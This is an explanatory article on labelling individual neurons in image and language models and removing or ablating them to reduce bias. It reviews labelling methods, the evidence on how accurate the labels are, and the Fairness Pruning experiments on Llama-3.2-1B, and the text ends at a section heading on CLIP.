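# Neuron labels and neuron removal as tools against bias and harm in AI models

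## What is a neuron, and how can one be removed or altered?

A neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic units called neurons, whose settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. Researchers sometimes study what a network has learned by examining its neurons one at a time, describing each one briefly, and searching the descriptions for anything connected with race, gender, religion or offensive content. Some then switch off the matching neurons, hoping that the network will treat people more equally or stop producing harmful text.

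People call this "neurosurgery" because it aims at a small cut in a known place. The usual way to correct a trained model is to train it further, which can change all of its weights (the numbers that training sets) and damage abilities nobody meant to change. Removing a handful of neurons would leave the rest of the model unchanged. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, switched off at most 40 of the 131,072 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, without any retraining. They say their method for finding the neurons can run in minutes on a consumer graphics card. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, warn that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour, and even confirming it by experiment, does not automatically give reliable control over that behaviour.

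### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero, so the activation is zero unless the input matches the weights well enough.

In an image network, the typical neuron is a convolutional unit. It takes in one small patch of the image, or of the previous layer's output, at a time and applies the same weights to every patch. This produces a grid of activations, which are high where the neuron's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on grass only when animals are nearby. Switching off a neuron like this means setting every activation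 in its grid to zero.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Part of each layer is a feed-forward block, and this is where the neurons are. If $x$ is the residual stream at some token, neuron $i$ in the original transformer design computes

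$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ holds the neuron's input weights and $b_i$ is a constant. The neuron also has a list of output weights, $v_i$. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on proteins, writes out what the block then adds to the residual stream: $a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots$, one term per neuron. (Some designs add one more constant.) Because the block's output is a plain sum, a researcher can delete one term and leave the others untouched, at least within that block.

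Llama models use a more complicated unit, the gated neuron. Its commonest form, SwiGLU, also appears in the Qwen3 and Mistral models, according to *Prox* (2026). A gated neuron has two lists of input weights and multiplies their results:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the other factor determines how strongly and with which sign. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive on one input and strongly negative on another, so the same neuron sometimes adds its output weights to the residual stream and sometimes subtracts them. Its example is a neuron whose gate responds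 when a verb is likely to come next, and whose other input weights respond to the word "review". When a verb is likely, this neuron strengthens "review" as the next word if the residual stream already favours it and weakens it further if the residual stream disfavours it, and removing the neuron removes both effects.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word "neuron" only where the network's design singles out individual numbers, for example by applying ReLU to each one separately. The residual stream has no neurons in this sense, because one could rotate all its coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes. Even under this narrow definition, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons per model in language models with two to four billion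 weights.

### Several operations under one name

Removing a neuron's contribution is called "ablation". Researchers do this in different ways, which can produce different results. If a toy layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 1 on some input, and output weights of 0.5 and −1, its single output is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5.

Zero ablation sets the first neuron's activation to zero, which makes the output −1. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. If that average is 2, the output becomes 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. If a positive output means "grant the loan" and a negative one means "refuse", then for the same applicant the intact network grants the loan, the network with the zeroed neuron refuses it, and the network with the averaged neuron gives an output exactly on the boundary between the two.

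A researcher can also alter a neuron without removing it, by scaling its activation up or down or by fixing the activation at a chosen value. The table shows the effect of each operation on the first neuron, for the original input and for a second input where that neuron's activation was already zero.

| Change to the first neuron | Output for activations 3 and 1 | Output for activations 0 and 1 |
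|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −1 |
| Activation set to zero | −1 | −1 |
| Activation replaced by its average, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation halved | −0.25 | −1 |
| Activation fixed at 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weights set to zero | −1 | −1 |

Zeroing or scaling a neuron's activation has no effect on inputs that leave the neuron inactive. Replacing the activation with its average or a fixed value changes the output even on those inputs, because it inserts an activation that the neuron did not have. Using the average to repair one kind of answer therefore also changes, by some amount, answers to which the neuron contributed nothing.

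The changes to activations happen while the model runs, and removing the extra code restores the original model. Setting weights to zero instead changes the stored model. For each neuron they removed from a gated block, Martra and colleagues zeroed the gate weights, the other input weights and the output weights, although by the formula above, zeroing any one of the three would have removed the neuron's contribution. This has the same effect on the output as applying zero ablation on every input. A permanent version of mean ablation would also require adding a constant to the block's output to replace the neuron's average contribution (in the toy layer, 2 × 0.5 = 1).

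The average can be computed in different ways. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes it over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. It also describes using an average over altered prompts instead, or the activation from another randomly drawn input, which is called resample ablation. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) observes that a neuron's activations often cluster around one prominent value, and tries that value as the replacement. An average can easily fall between clusters, at a value the neuron seldom takes.

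Researchers have disagreed since at least 2018 about which replacement disturbs a network least. In image networks trained on small photographs, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing a neuron's output with zero did significantly less damage than replacing it with its average. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this in general; the less damaging method depended on the activation function, the training method and the layer. Work on transformers has tended to favour the average. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component and may therefore act as a strong signal to later layers, whereas the average comes closer to no information. Experiments in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large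 Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zeroing more damaging, though they removed much larger components than single neurons.

The choice of replacement value may not matter much for coarse questions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to a given domain of tasks. In one domain, zeroing them lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the domain's own tasks and by 0.7 points on other tasks. In every domain, replacing their activations with averages or with activations from altered prompts also hurt the domain's own tasks more than others. Li and Subramani, who used zero ablation on neurons and larger components, repeated their experiments with averages and drew the same conclusions. The choice may matter more for bias scores, because the effects are smaller. All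 eight edits that Martra and colleagues made to Llama-3.2-1B changed the overall English bias score by less than half a percentage point, and shifts that small may not persist with a different replacement value.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Ablation removes everything a neuron does, so it can cause unintended harm when the neuron does several things. Many neurons do, and these are called polysemantic. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* shows an image neuron that responds to dog faces and to cupcakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition. The neuron must activate strongly for at least two distinct concepts, and changing those activations must influence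 the model's behaviour for both.

One reason polysemantic neurons exist is that a network can have more concepts to represent than neurons, so some neurons have to serve several concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with colours on two neurons. Red can be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), but that leaves no neuron for a third colour. If the network represents purple as (0.7, 0.7), both neurons become polysemantic. Setting the first neuron to zero to remove red then also changes purple to (0, 0.7), which the rest of the network cannot distinguish from a weak blue.

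This kind of sharing works when concepts are rare, because two rare concepts seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a tiny network with five concepts and only two dimensions to hold them. When all the concepts were common, the network learned to represent the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They were cautious about applying this result to real networks, but they also observed that neurons in large language models seem rarely to match one clean concept. If rarity also encourages sharing in full-sized models, then the neurons that represent the groups mentioned least in training text would also represent the most unrelated concepts, and removing them would do the most collateral damage,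 though this is a conjecture that the toy network does not test.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that even without crowding, a network can have polysemantic neurons if its concepts lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. In the colour example, red at (0.7, 0.7) and blue at (0.7, −0.7) stay distinct, but each neuron responds to both.

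This is why many researchers now work with sparse autoencoder features. These are directions across many neurons' activations that a second network has learned to pick out, and they often match one concept better than a neuron does. Unlike neurons, which are physical parts of the model, these features are estimates, and Shi and colleagues stress that the model does not necessarily use a feature just because someone can describe it well.

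### Detecting a group and treating it worse

In the formula for a neuron, the "bias" is the constant $b_i$, which has nothing to do with prejudice. In the social sense, bias covers unequal descriptions of groups and unequal advice or outcomes for them. When Martra and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B continue a sentence about passengers' feelings as a Sikh man boards a plane, it wrote that "he was a terrorist", which is an unequal description. An unequal outcome would be a model recommending a Christian applicant for a job and rejecting an otherwise identical Muslim one.

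A neuron that responds to a group does not necessarily contribute to either kind of bias. Some image neurons in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* respond mainly to female faces or to Asian faces. This shows that the network detects these faces, but whether it treats women or Asian people worse depends on how later layers use the neurons' activations.

Suppose the first neuron in the toy layer has an activation of 3 for Muslim applicants and 0 for Christian ones, and the output is a score for the job. With an output weight of −0.5, the neuron lowers Muslim applicants' scores by 1.5 points. With a weight of zero, its activation still differs by religion but doesn't affect the score. With a weight of 0.5, it raises Muslim applicants' scores by 1.5 points. If other neurons lower those scores by the same amount, the effects cancel, and removing this neuron would leave Muslim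 applicants 1.5 points behind otherwise identical Christian applicants.

The method in *Fairness Pruning* cannot separate these cases. Martra and colleagues fed the model pairs of prompts that differed only in the group mentioned, and measured how much each neuron's average activation changed between the two, ignoring the direction of the change. The neuron that reacted most strongly to religion, number 166 in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, scored 32% higher than the next neuron. They removed only this neuron and ran BBQ, a question-answering test that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes. On the questions about religion, the bias score fell from 5.33% to 5.00% when the text left the answer open, and rose from 3.74% to 4.76% when the text made the answer clear. Across all categories, both scores barely changed. Martra and colleagues conclude that the remaining neurons compensate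 for the missing one, but the results would be equally well explained if neuron 166 responds to religion and has little effect on the model's answers.

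## How do neurons get labels, and how accurate are they?

Martra and colleagues found neuron 166 by comparing activations, without a description of what it responds to. If every neuron had a written description, an auditor could search for words such as "religion" or "women" and get a list of neurons to examine. Writing the descriptions by hand is slow. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), one team member took about 3.6 minutes per neuron to label 100 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. At that rate, one person would need more than 27,000 hours to label all 458,752 neurons in the model, so researchers have written programs to do it.

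### Matching neurons to a fixed list of concepts

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels neurons in image networks. It needs a set of images in which people or other programs have already marked the pixels that show grass, a dog, a wheel and so on. The network processes these images, and the program records the pixels where a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. It then compares those pixels with the pixels for each concept on the list. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the measure it uses, intersection over union (IoU):

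$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels where the neuron is active and the concept is present}}{\text{pixels where the neuron is active or the concept is present, or both}}$$

A neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, "grass" covers 150 pixels, and 60 pixels belong to both. The IoU for "grass" is 60 / (100 + 150 − 60), or about 0.32. If "plant" covers 400 pixels and shares 70 with the neuron, its IoU is 70 / (100 + 400 − 70), or about 0.16. "Plant" covers more of the neuron's active pixels, but its IoU is lower because it also covers many pixels where the neuron is inactive.

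The weakness of this method is that it can only assign labels from its list. The neuron that activates on grass only when animals are nearby could get the label "grass" or the label "animal", and nobody could tell from either label that it was wrong. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives another example, a neuron that responds to splashes of water, which have no clear equivalent on the list. An auditor looking for a neuron that responds to headscarves would find nothing unless headscarves were on the list.

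### Writing labels from exemplars

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILAN, a method that labels neurons with free-form text. For each neuron, MILAN collects the 15 images that produce the highest activations and highlights the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. These highlighted images are the exemplars, $E$. A good description $d$ is one that people would be likely to write for these exemplars and unlikely to write for other neurons. MILAN estimates these two probabilities with separate models.

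The first is an image-captioning model, which estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person who saw these exemplars would write $d$. The second is a small language model, which estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ about any neuron at all. To train both, the researchers took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and paid three people per neuron to describe what its exemplars had in common. When MILAN labels a new neuron, the captioning model proposes up to 50 likely descriptions, and MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

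$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

In an example with invented probabilities, the label "grass near animals" has $p(d \mid E) = 0.02$ and $p(d) = 0.001$, while "outdoor scenes" has $p(d \mid E) = 0.05$ and $p(d) = 0.2$. People who saw the exemplars would write "outdoor scenes" two and a half times as often as "grass near animals", but they would also write it for a fifth of all neurons. With natural logarithms, "grass near animals" scores −3.91 + 1.38 = −2.53 and "outdoor scenes" scores −3.00 + 0.32 = −2.67, so MILAN picks "grass near animals".

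The specific label wins only narrowly at a weight of 0.2, and the vague label would win at any weight below about 0.17. A weight of 1 would favour specific labels much more strongly, but it would also penalise every common word, including "the", so the descriptions tend not to read as normal English.

The researchers tested MILAN by comparing its labels with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On networks that MILAN had not seen in training, it scored 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.27 to 0.34 for the captioning model without the second term. MILAN made some glaring errors, such as labelling brass instruments as noodle dishes and leaving cupcakes out of its label for the neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

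The people who wrote the human labels saw only the 15 exemplar images for each neuron, so agreement with them shows that MILAN describes those images much as a person would. It does not show what the neuron does on other images. The paper calls these comparisons a sanity check, not direct evidence of reliability, but then uses the labels to find neurons that respond to faces and to delete neurons that respond to text in pictures.

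### Predicting activations from the label

For language models, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, found a way to score labels without any human descriptions. They worked at OpenAI and used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that activated the neuron strongly, together with the activation on each token, and writes a short label.
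2. GPT-4 then receives only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score near 0 means that the label is of no use for predicting them.

OpenAI published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. It reported that more than 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, but the vast majority scored poorly. Choi and colleagues put the average at 0.151. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), adds that scores fell in deeper layers and dropped sharply when the labelled model was larger. Scores rose with the size of the labelling model, but slowly.

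One experiment in those notes suggests that the neurons themselves limited the scores more than GPT-4's explanations did. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for easily explained directions across many neurons, adjusting each direction to raise its score. With the same labelling method, these directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for single neurons in that layer. The comparison favours the directions because the search optimised the same score, but much higher scores for directions are what one would expect if most neurons are polysemantic.

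Bills and colleagues also designed a score that takes the model's output into account. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how far the model's next-word probabilities shift. It then compares this with the shift from replacing the activations with their average:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{shift with predicted activations}}{\text{shift with average activation}}$$

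If the predicted activations shift the probabilities by 0.02 and the average shifts them by 0.10, the score is 0.8. This calculation takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

Even a perfect ablation score would not show what a neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases, but the effect of removing the neuron would depend on which case it was.

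### Labels for a newer model

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, applied an improved version of this method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote two labels for each neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative, because Llama's neurons are gated and can have strongly negative activations. One neuron's most negative activations are on text about Portland and Puget Sound, and some of its most positive are on mentions of the east coast.

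The main change was to write many candidate labels and keep the best. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates for each neuron from different selections of exemplars, and a fine-tuned Llama model predicted activations from each candidate. Scores can vary widely between candidates for the same neuron. For one neuron, a label about "technical or context-specific words" scored 0.04, while a label that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Labeling cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total.

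On 100 neurons, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the human expert's averaged 0.55, even though the expert could revise each label after seeing its score. The automatic labels may have had an advantage, because the model that predicted the activations had been trained on labels from a similar program. With a larger Llama model that had no such training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Choi and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuned predictor can pick up patterns in the wording that mean nothing to people, and so give high scores to labels people would find less clear.

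The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 therefore overstates the progress since 2023. A fairer comparison is with 0.38, because an untuned model made the predictions in both cases. Even so, the two projects labelled different models and drew their exemplars from different text. The labels have probably improved a good deal, but these scores can't show by how much.

Two of the limits Choi and colleagues describe matter for anyone looking for bias. The labels are based on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, but the neurons that contribute most to a given answer are often active at lower levels, which the labels may not describe. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. If that text were a job application, an auditor who trusted the label could conclude that the model was reacting to the applicant's religion.

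### Testing labels on sentences written to expose errors

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-scoring GPT-2 XL labels. They counted about 1,700 labels with scores of at least 0.8 and drew 300 of these at random.

Huang and colleagues first tested each label as a prediction that the neuron activates on everything that fits the label and on nothing else. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence around each. The neurons activated on 64% of them, a precision of 0.64. To measure recall, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fitted the label. Half of them did, so the recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are, averaged 0.56. It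 was zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons.

A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", so it seems to have been responding partly to a grammatical pattern that days of the week share. Another neuron, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to big changes as to small ones. Huang and colleagues examined 100 labels whose neurons also activated on inputs the label didn't describe, and found at least six where those inputs included the opposite of the label. Most often, the extra inputs were unrelated to the label and formed a coherent concept of their own, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

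If the same thing happened with a label such as "women", the neuron might respond equally to men. Removing it would then be a poor way to change how the model treats women compared with men, and someone who read only the label wouldn't know this.

The test counted any activation above zero as active, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowered the recall as much as a strong one did. A higher threshold might have improved the recall, but it could also have lowered the precision, because fewer of the words that fit the label would have counted as activating the neuron.

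The recall figure means that half of the inputs that activate a typical neuron fit its label. It does not measure what fraction of the neurons that respond to religion would turn up in a search for "religion". Measuring that would require a complete list of those neurons from some other source.

### Why high scores miss these errors

All 300 labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test, and yet they were wrong about half the time in one direction and a third of the time in the other. Within this group, the F1 score and OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1, so a higher score was no sign of a more accurate label. (The scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.)

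Huang and colleagues trace the discrepancy to how OpenAI chose its test excerpts. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five excerpts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The mistake can show up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $q$ of all excerpts do, the chance of catching the mistake is

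$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, that chance is about 0.5%. The rest of the time, the label can get a perfect score even though it is wrong for one of the two years it names.

The same arithmetic applies to groups that text seldom mentions. If a neuron responds only to Christianity and its label is "religious groups", five random excerpts will rarely include one about Sikhs or Jains. The label would still score high, and an auditor would wrongly believe that the neuron responds to Sikhs too.

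Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a general test of scoring methods. They start with a neuron that activates only on pets, and they use six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table shows how three measures rate four possible labels for this neuron.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
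| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on pets, recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, because everything that activates the neuron is an animal. Precision gives "pet" the same score as "dog". Only IoU scores the correct label, "pet", above both alternatives.

They then applied 18 measures to real neurons in vision and language models. In one test, they made each neuron's correct label too broad by applying it to twice as many inputs, with the extra ones chosen at random. A sound measure should give the broader label a lower score. Correlation did so for 99.9% of neurons when the inputs were a fair sample, but for only 60% when half the inputs came from the neuron's highest activations and half were random, as in OpenAI's test. In a second test, they made the labels too narrow. Five measures passed both tests: correlation on a fair sample, cosine similarity, F1,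 IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

The same concern applies to Choi and colleagues' scores, which they based on the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and only five random ones, a mixture weighted even more heavily towards the top. Many of their labels could therefore be too broad despite the average score of 0.61. After using the labels themselves, they report that changing a model's behaviour requires more precise ones. The 2017 method used a measure that passes both tests, although its list of concepts was crude.

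### Encoded and used

A more accurate label would still only describe when a neuron is active. Researchers distinguish between information that a neuron encodes and information that the model uses. A neuron encodes a concept if one can tell from its activation whether the concept is present. The model uses that information if changing the activation changes the output in the way one would expect for that concept. In the toy hiring model from the previous section, the neuron with an output weight of zero encodes the applicant's religion perfectly, but the model does not use that information.

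As an extension of their first test, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect a label's concept from the activations of 16 neurons. The F1 score was 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to the concept, and 0.69 with 16 neurons chosen at random from a layer. Information about most concepts is apparently spread so widely that a classifier can detect them from almost any handful of neurons.

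Their second test therefore measured whether the model uses a neuron as its label suggests. It needs a task that the model always gets right and whose answer depends on the concept. For instance, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers also run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the activation of a neuron labeled "years". They then run the first prompt again, replacing the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year to the rest of the model, the answer should change to 2001. This causal test is more demanding than ablation, because the swap must produce one particular new answer, while ablation only tests whether the output changes.

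The test covered six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time, and plurals. Together these accounted for about 80,000 of the GPT-2 XL labels, or 27%. Each concept had two tasks, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. One task was to continue "Alice didn't come because" with the right pronoun, which depends on the gender the model associates with the name.

Swapping a single neuron never had the intended effect on any task tested, so the researchers swapped groups, from 1% of the neurons up to all of them. They chose the groups by how strongly the GPT-4 labels tied the neurons to the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test prompts, or at random. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as the random ones. The only exception was numbers, where the neurons chosen by label did better than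 the random ones. The neurons chosen by activation did much better than both other groups on every task.

That last comparison is damaging for the labels because it shows that influential groups of neurons existed and the labels did not lead to them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the causal effect, so the labels' poor result can't be explained by saying that small groups of neurons never matter much in a large model. This way of choosing neurons did have the advantage of using the test prompts themselves. Huang and colleagues conclude that somebody who used the labels to decide which neurons to edit would do about as well by picking neurons at random.

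A better labelling method would solve only part of this problem, because even the influential groups contained hundreds of neurons. In the middle and later layers, the researchers saw effects only when they combined several consecutive layers. An auditor who searches for a label and removes the five best matches is removing far fewer neurons than any group that worked in this test. But the evidence comes from a single model, far smaller than today's, and Huang and colleagues say their findings should not be assumed to apply directly to models with a different design.

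### Newer labels

Labelling methods from 2025 and 2026 address several of these faults. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives polysemantic neurons several labels each. It splits a broad first description into parts, groups the parts into distinct meanings, and revises each meaning after checking it against the neuron's activations. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to describe a neuron's inputs and its effects separately. The first description covers what kind of text activates the neuron. For the second, the language model receives a list of possible next words, each scored from −10 to 10 for how much the neuron suppressed or promoted it, and describes what the promoted words have in common. This second description could show whether OpenAI's full-stop neuron promotes capital letters.

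*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from the weights instead of exemplars, because the weights don't depend on which text a researcher collects. One reason given in the paper is that the choice of input text can bias what a researcher sees, and it cites *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) on this point.

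Their method, ROTATE, compares a neuron's weights with every token in the model's vocabulary, which gives a number for each token. For output weights, a high number means that the neuron promotes the token. If a few tokens have extreme values and the rest are near zero, the weights probably represent one clear concept. This pattern is less clear for a polysemantic neuron, so ROTATE searches for directions close to the neuron's weights that show it more clearly. After finding one, it hides the extreme tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. A language model then describes each direction from its top tokens and from text that activates it, and Avrahamy and colleagues combine these descriptions into a label for the whole neuron. In head-to-head comparisons, these labels won two to three times as often as labels from exemplars, including labels made by Choi and colleagues' method.

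A label can win a comparison and still be inaccurate, and many descriptions failed when the researchers tested them individually. A language model wrote 40 examples that fitted a description and 40 that did not, and the description passed if the neuron's average activation was reliably higher on the first set. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% and 58% of descriptions passed. In two layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, 46% and 47% passed. Descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features passed 33% to 49% of the time, and random descriptions 17% to 25%. A description could pass even if the neuron stayed inactive on many of the fitting examples. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that tests with generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow, so some of the descriptions that passed probably cover only part of what activates the neuron.

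Labels for image neurons have improved in a similar way. Bai et al. (2025) report in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that their labels were chosen as the best description of a neuron more than twice as often as those of the strongest earlier method. *LINE* (2026) tests its labels by using an image-editing model to remove only the object that the label names, then checking whether the neuron's activation falls. This test would miss the error of labelling the grass-and-animals neuron "animal" unless the researchers also removed the grass, because removing the animals would silence that neuron just as it would silence a true animal neuron.

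### Newer tests

Some recent tests make labels easier to check without making the check stricter. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a language model ten descriptions and evidence about one neuron, and asks it to pick the one correct description. In a second version, the model gets one description and ten excerpts, and has to pick the five that activated the neuron. Both versions measure whether a label distinguishes its neuron from others. But a label that is much too broad can still be the obvious choice if the nine wrong descriptions are about unrelated subjects. The second version also uses only excerpts that strongly activated some neuron, which leaves out the weaker activations that Choi and colleagues were worried about.

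*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives formal guarantees about when a neuron's label is trustworthy. It can do this because labelling is the reverse of ordinary machine learning. Researchers search for a concept that matches a neuron in a given network, instead of training a network to match a given concept. Guarantees of this type usually assume that future inputs resemble the sample used to choose the label, which an auditor often cannot assume.

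*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether labels still hold when the inputs change. The labels described sparse autoencoder features, not neurons, in Google's Gemma-3-27B. The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne selected features that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a meaning. If such a label is right, the feature should also respond to the same sentence in Serbian.

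Features failed to respond to the Serbian version up to four times as often as to a rewording in English, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script. The fourfold figure is an upper bound because Karne selected the features using English. That selection does not inflate the difference between the alphabets, which only the script can explain. The labels did not indicate where the features would fail, so a feature labeled "violent content" could work well in an English audit but miss the same content in Serbian.

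It is harder to say whether the newer labels would do better in a causal test, because most of the new experiments test a different link. *LINE* changes the image and observes the neuron, which shows what activates the neuron but not how the neuron affects the network's output. Avrahamy and colleagues removed one direction at a time from a neuron's weights. They report that this suppressed either the neuron's response to the matching inputs or its promotion of the matching concept, and left its other behaviour largely unchanged. This is causal evidence that the descriptions correspond to separate parts of a neuron, but a claim about bias would also need evidence that the model's treatment of a person depends on that part. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a score based on interventions, but mainly for sparse autoencoder features, which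 it found much easier to interpret than neurons.

No one appears to have repeated Huang and colleagues' swap test on the labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi and colleagues report no causal test of their own and state that their labels do not describe how the model reaches its decisions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls for such tests on newer systems that put a model's whole internal state into words. It distinguishes a plausible description, which convinces a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model works. It argues that checking faithfulness requires changing the model's internals and comparing the result with what the description predicts.

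Researchers can also choose neurons without relying on labels. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) first identified a circuit of 500 connected components that together choose between "have" and "has" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers then looked up Choi and colleagues' labels and exemplars for the neurons in the circuit. Many concerned singular and plural. One had its most positive activations on the English word "it" and its most negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so it would be hard to find by searching the labels for "plural". If a label is wrong in this kind of study, the researchers may misunderstand why a neuron matters, but they have separate evidence that it does.

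## What have labels been used to find and delete?

Some image datasets blur every face so that models trained on them cannot learn information about the people in the pictures. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the paper that introduced MILAN, used its labels to check whether such models still learn to detect faces. The researchers labelled a selection of neurons in 12 image classifiers trained on a blurred version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the same neurons in classifiers trained on the unblurred photographs. They then searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected every match by hand.

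The ordinary models had 213 neurons that responded to human faces, while those trained on blurred faces had 142. Blurring reduced the number by a third, but the models could still detect faces in unblurred pictures. These 142 included the neurons mentioned earlier that respond mainly to female or Asian faces.

This matters to anyone who assumed that training a model on blurred data keeps it from detecting gender or ethnicity. But these classifiers identify objects, and the researchers did not test whether they do so less accurately when the person in the photograph is a woman.

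The counts also depend on MILAN's labels, because hand inspection can remove neurons wrongly labeled as face neurons but misses face neurons with labels such as "hair" or "people". If such labels were more common among face neurons in the blurred models, part of the drop from 213 to 142 would be due to the labels rather than the blurring.

### Offensive associations in CLIP

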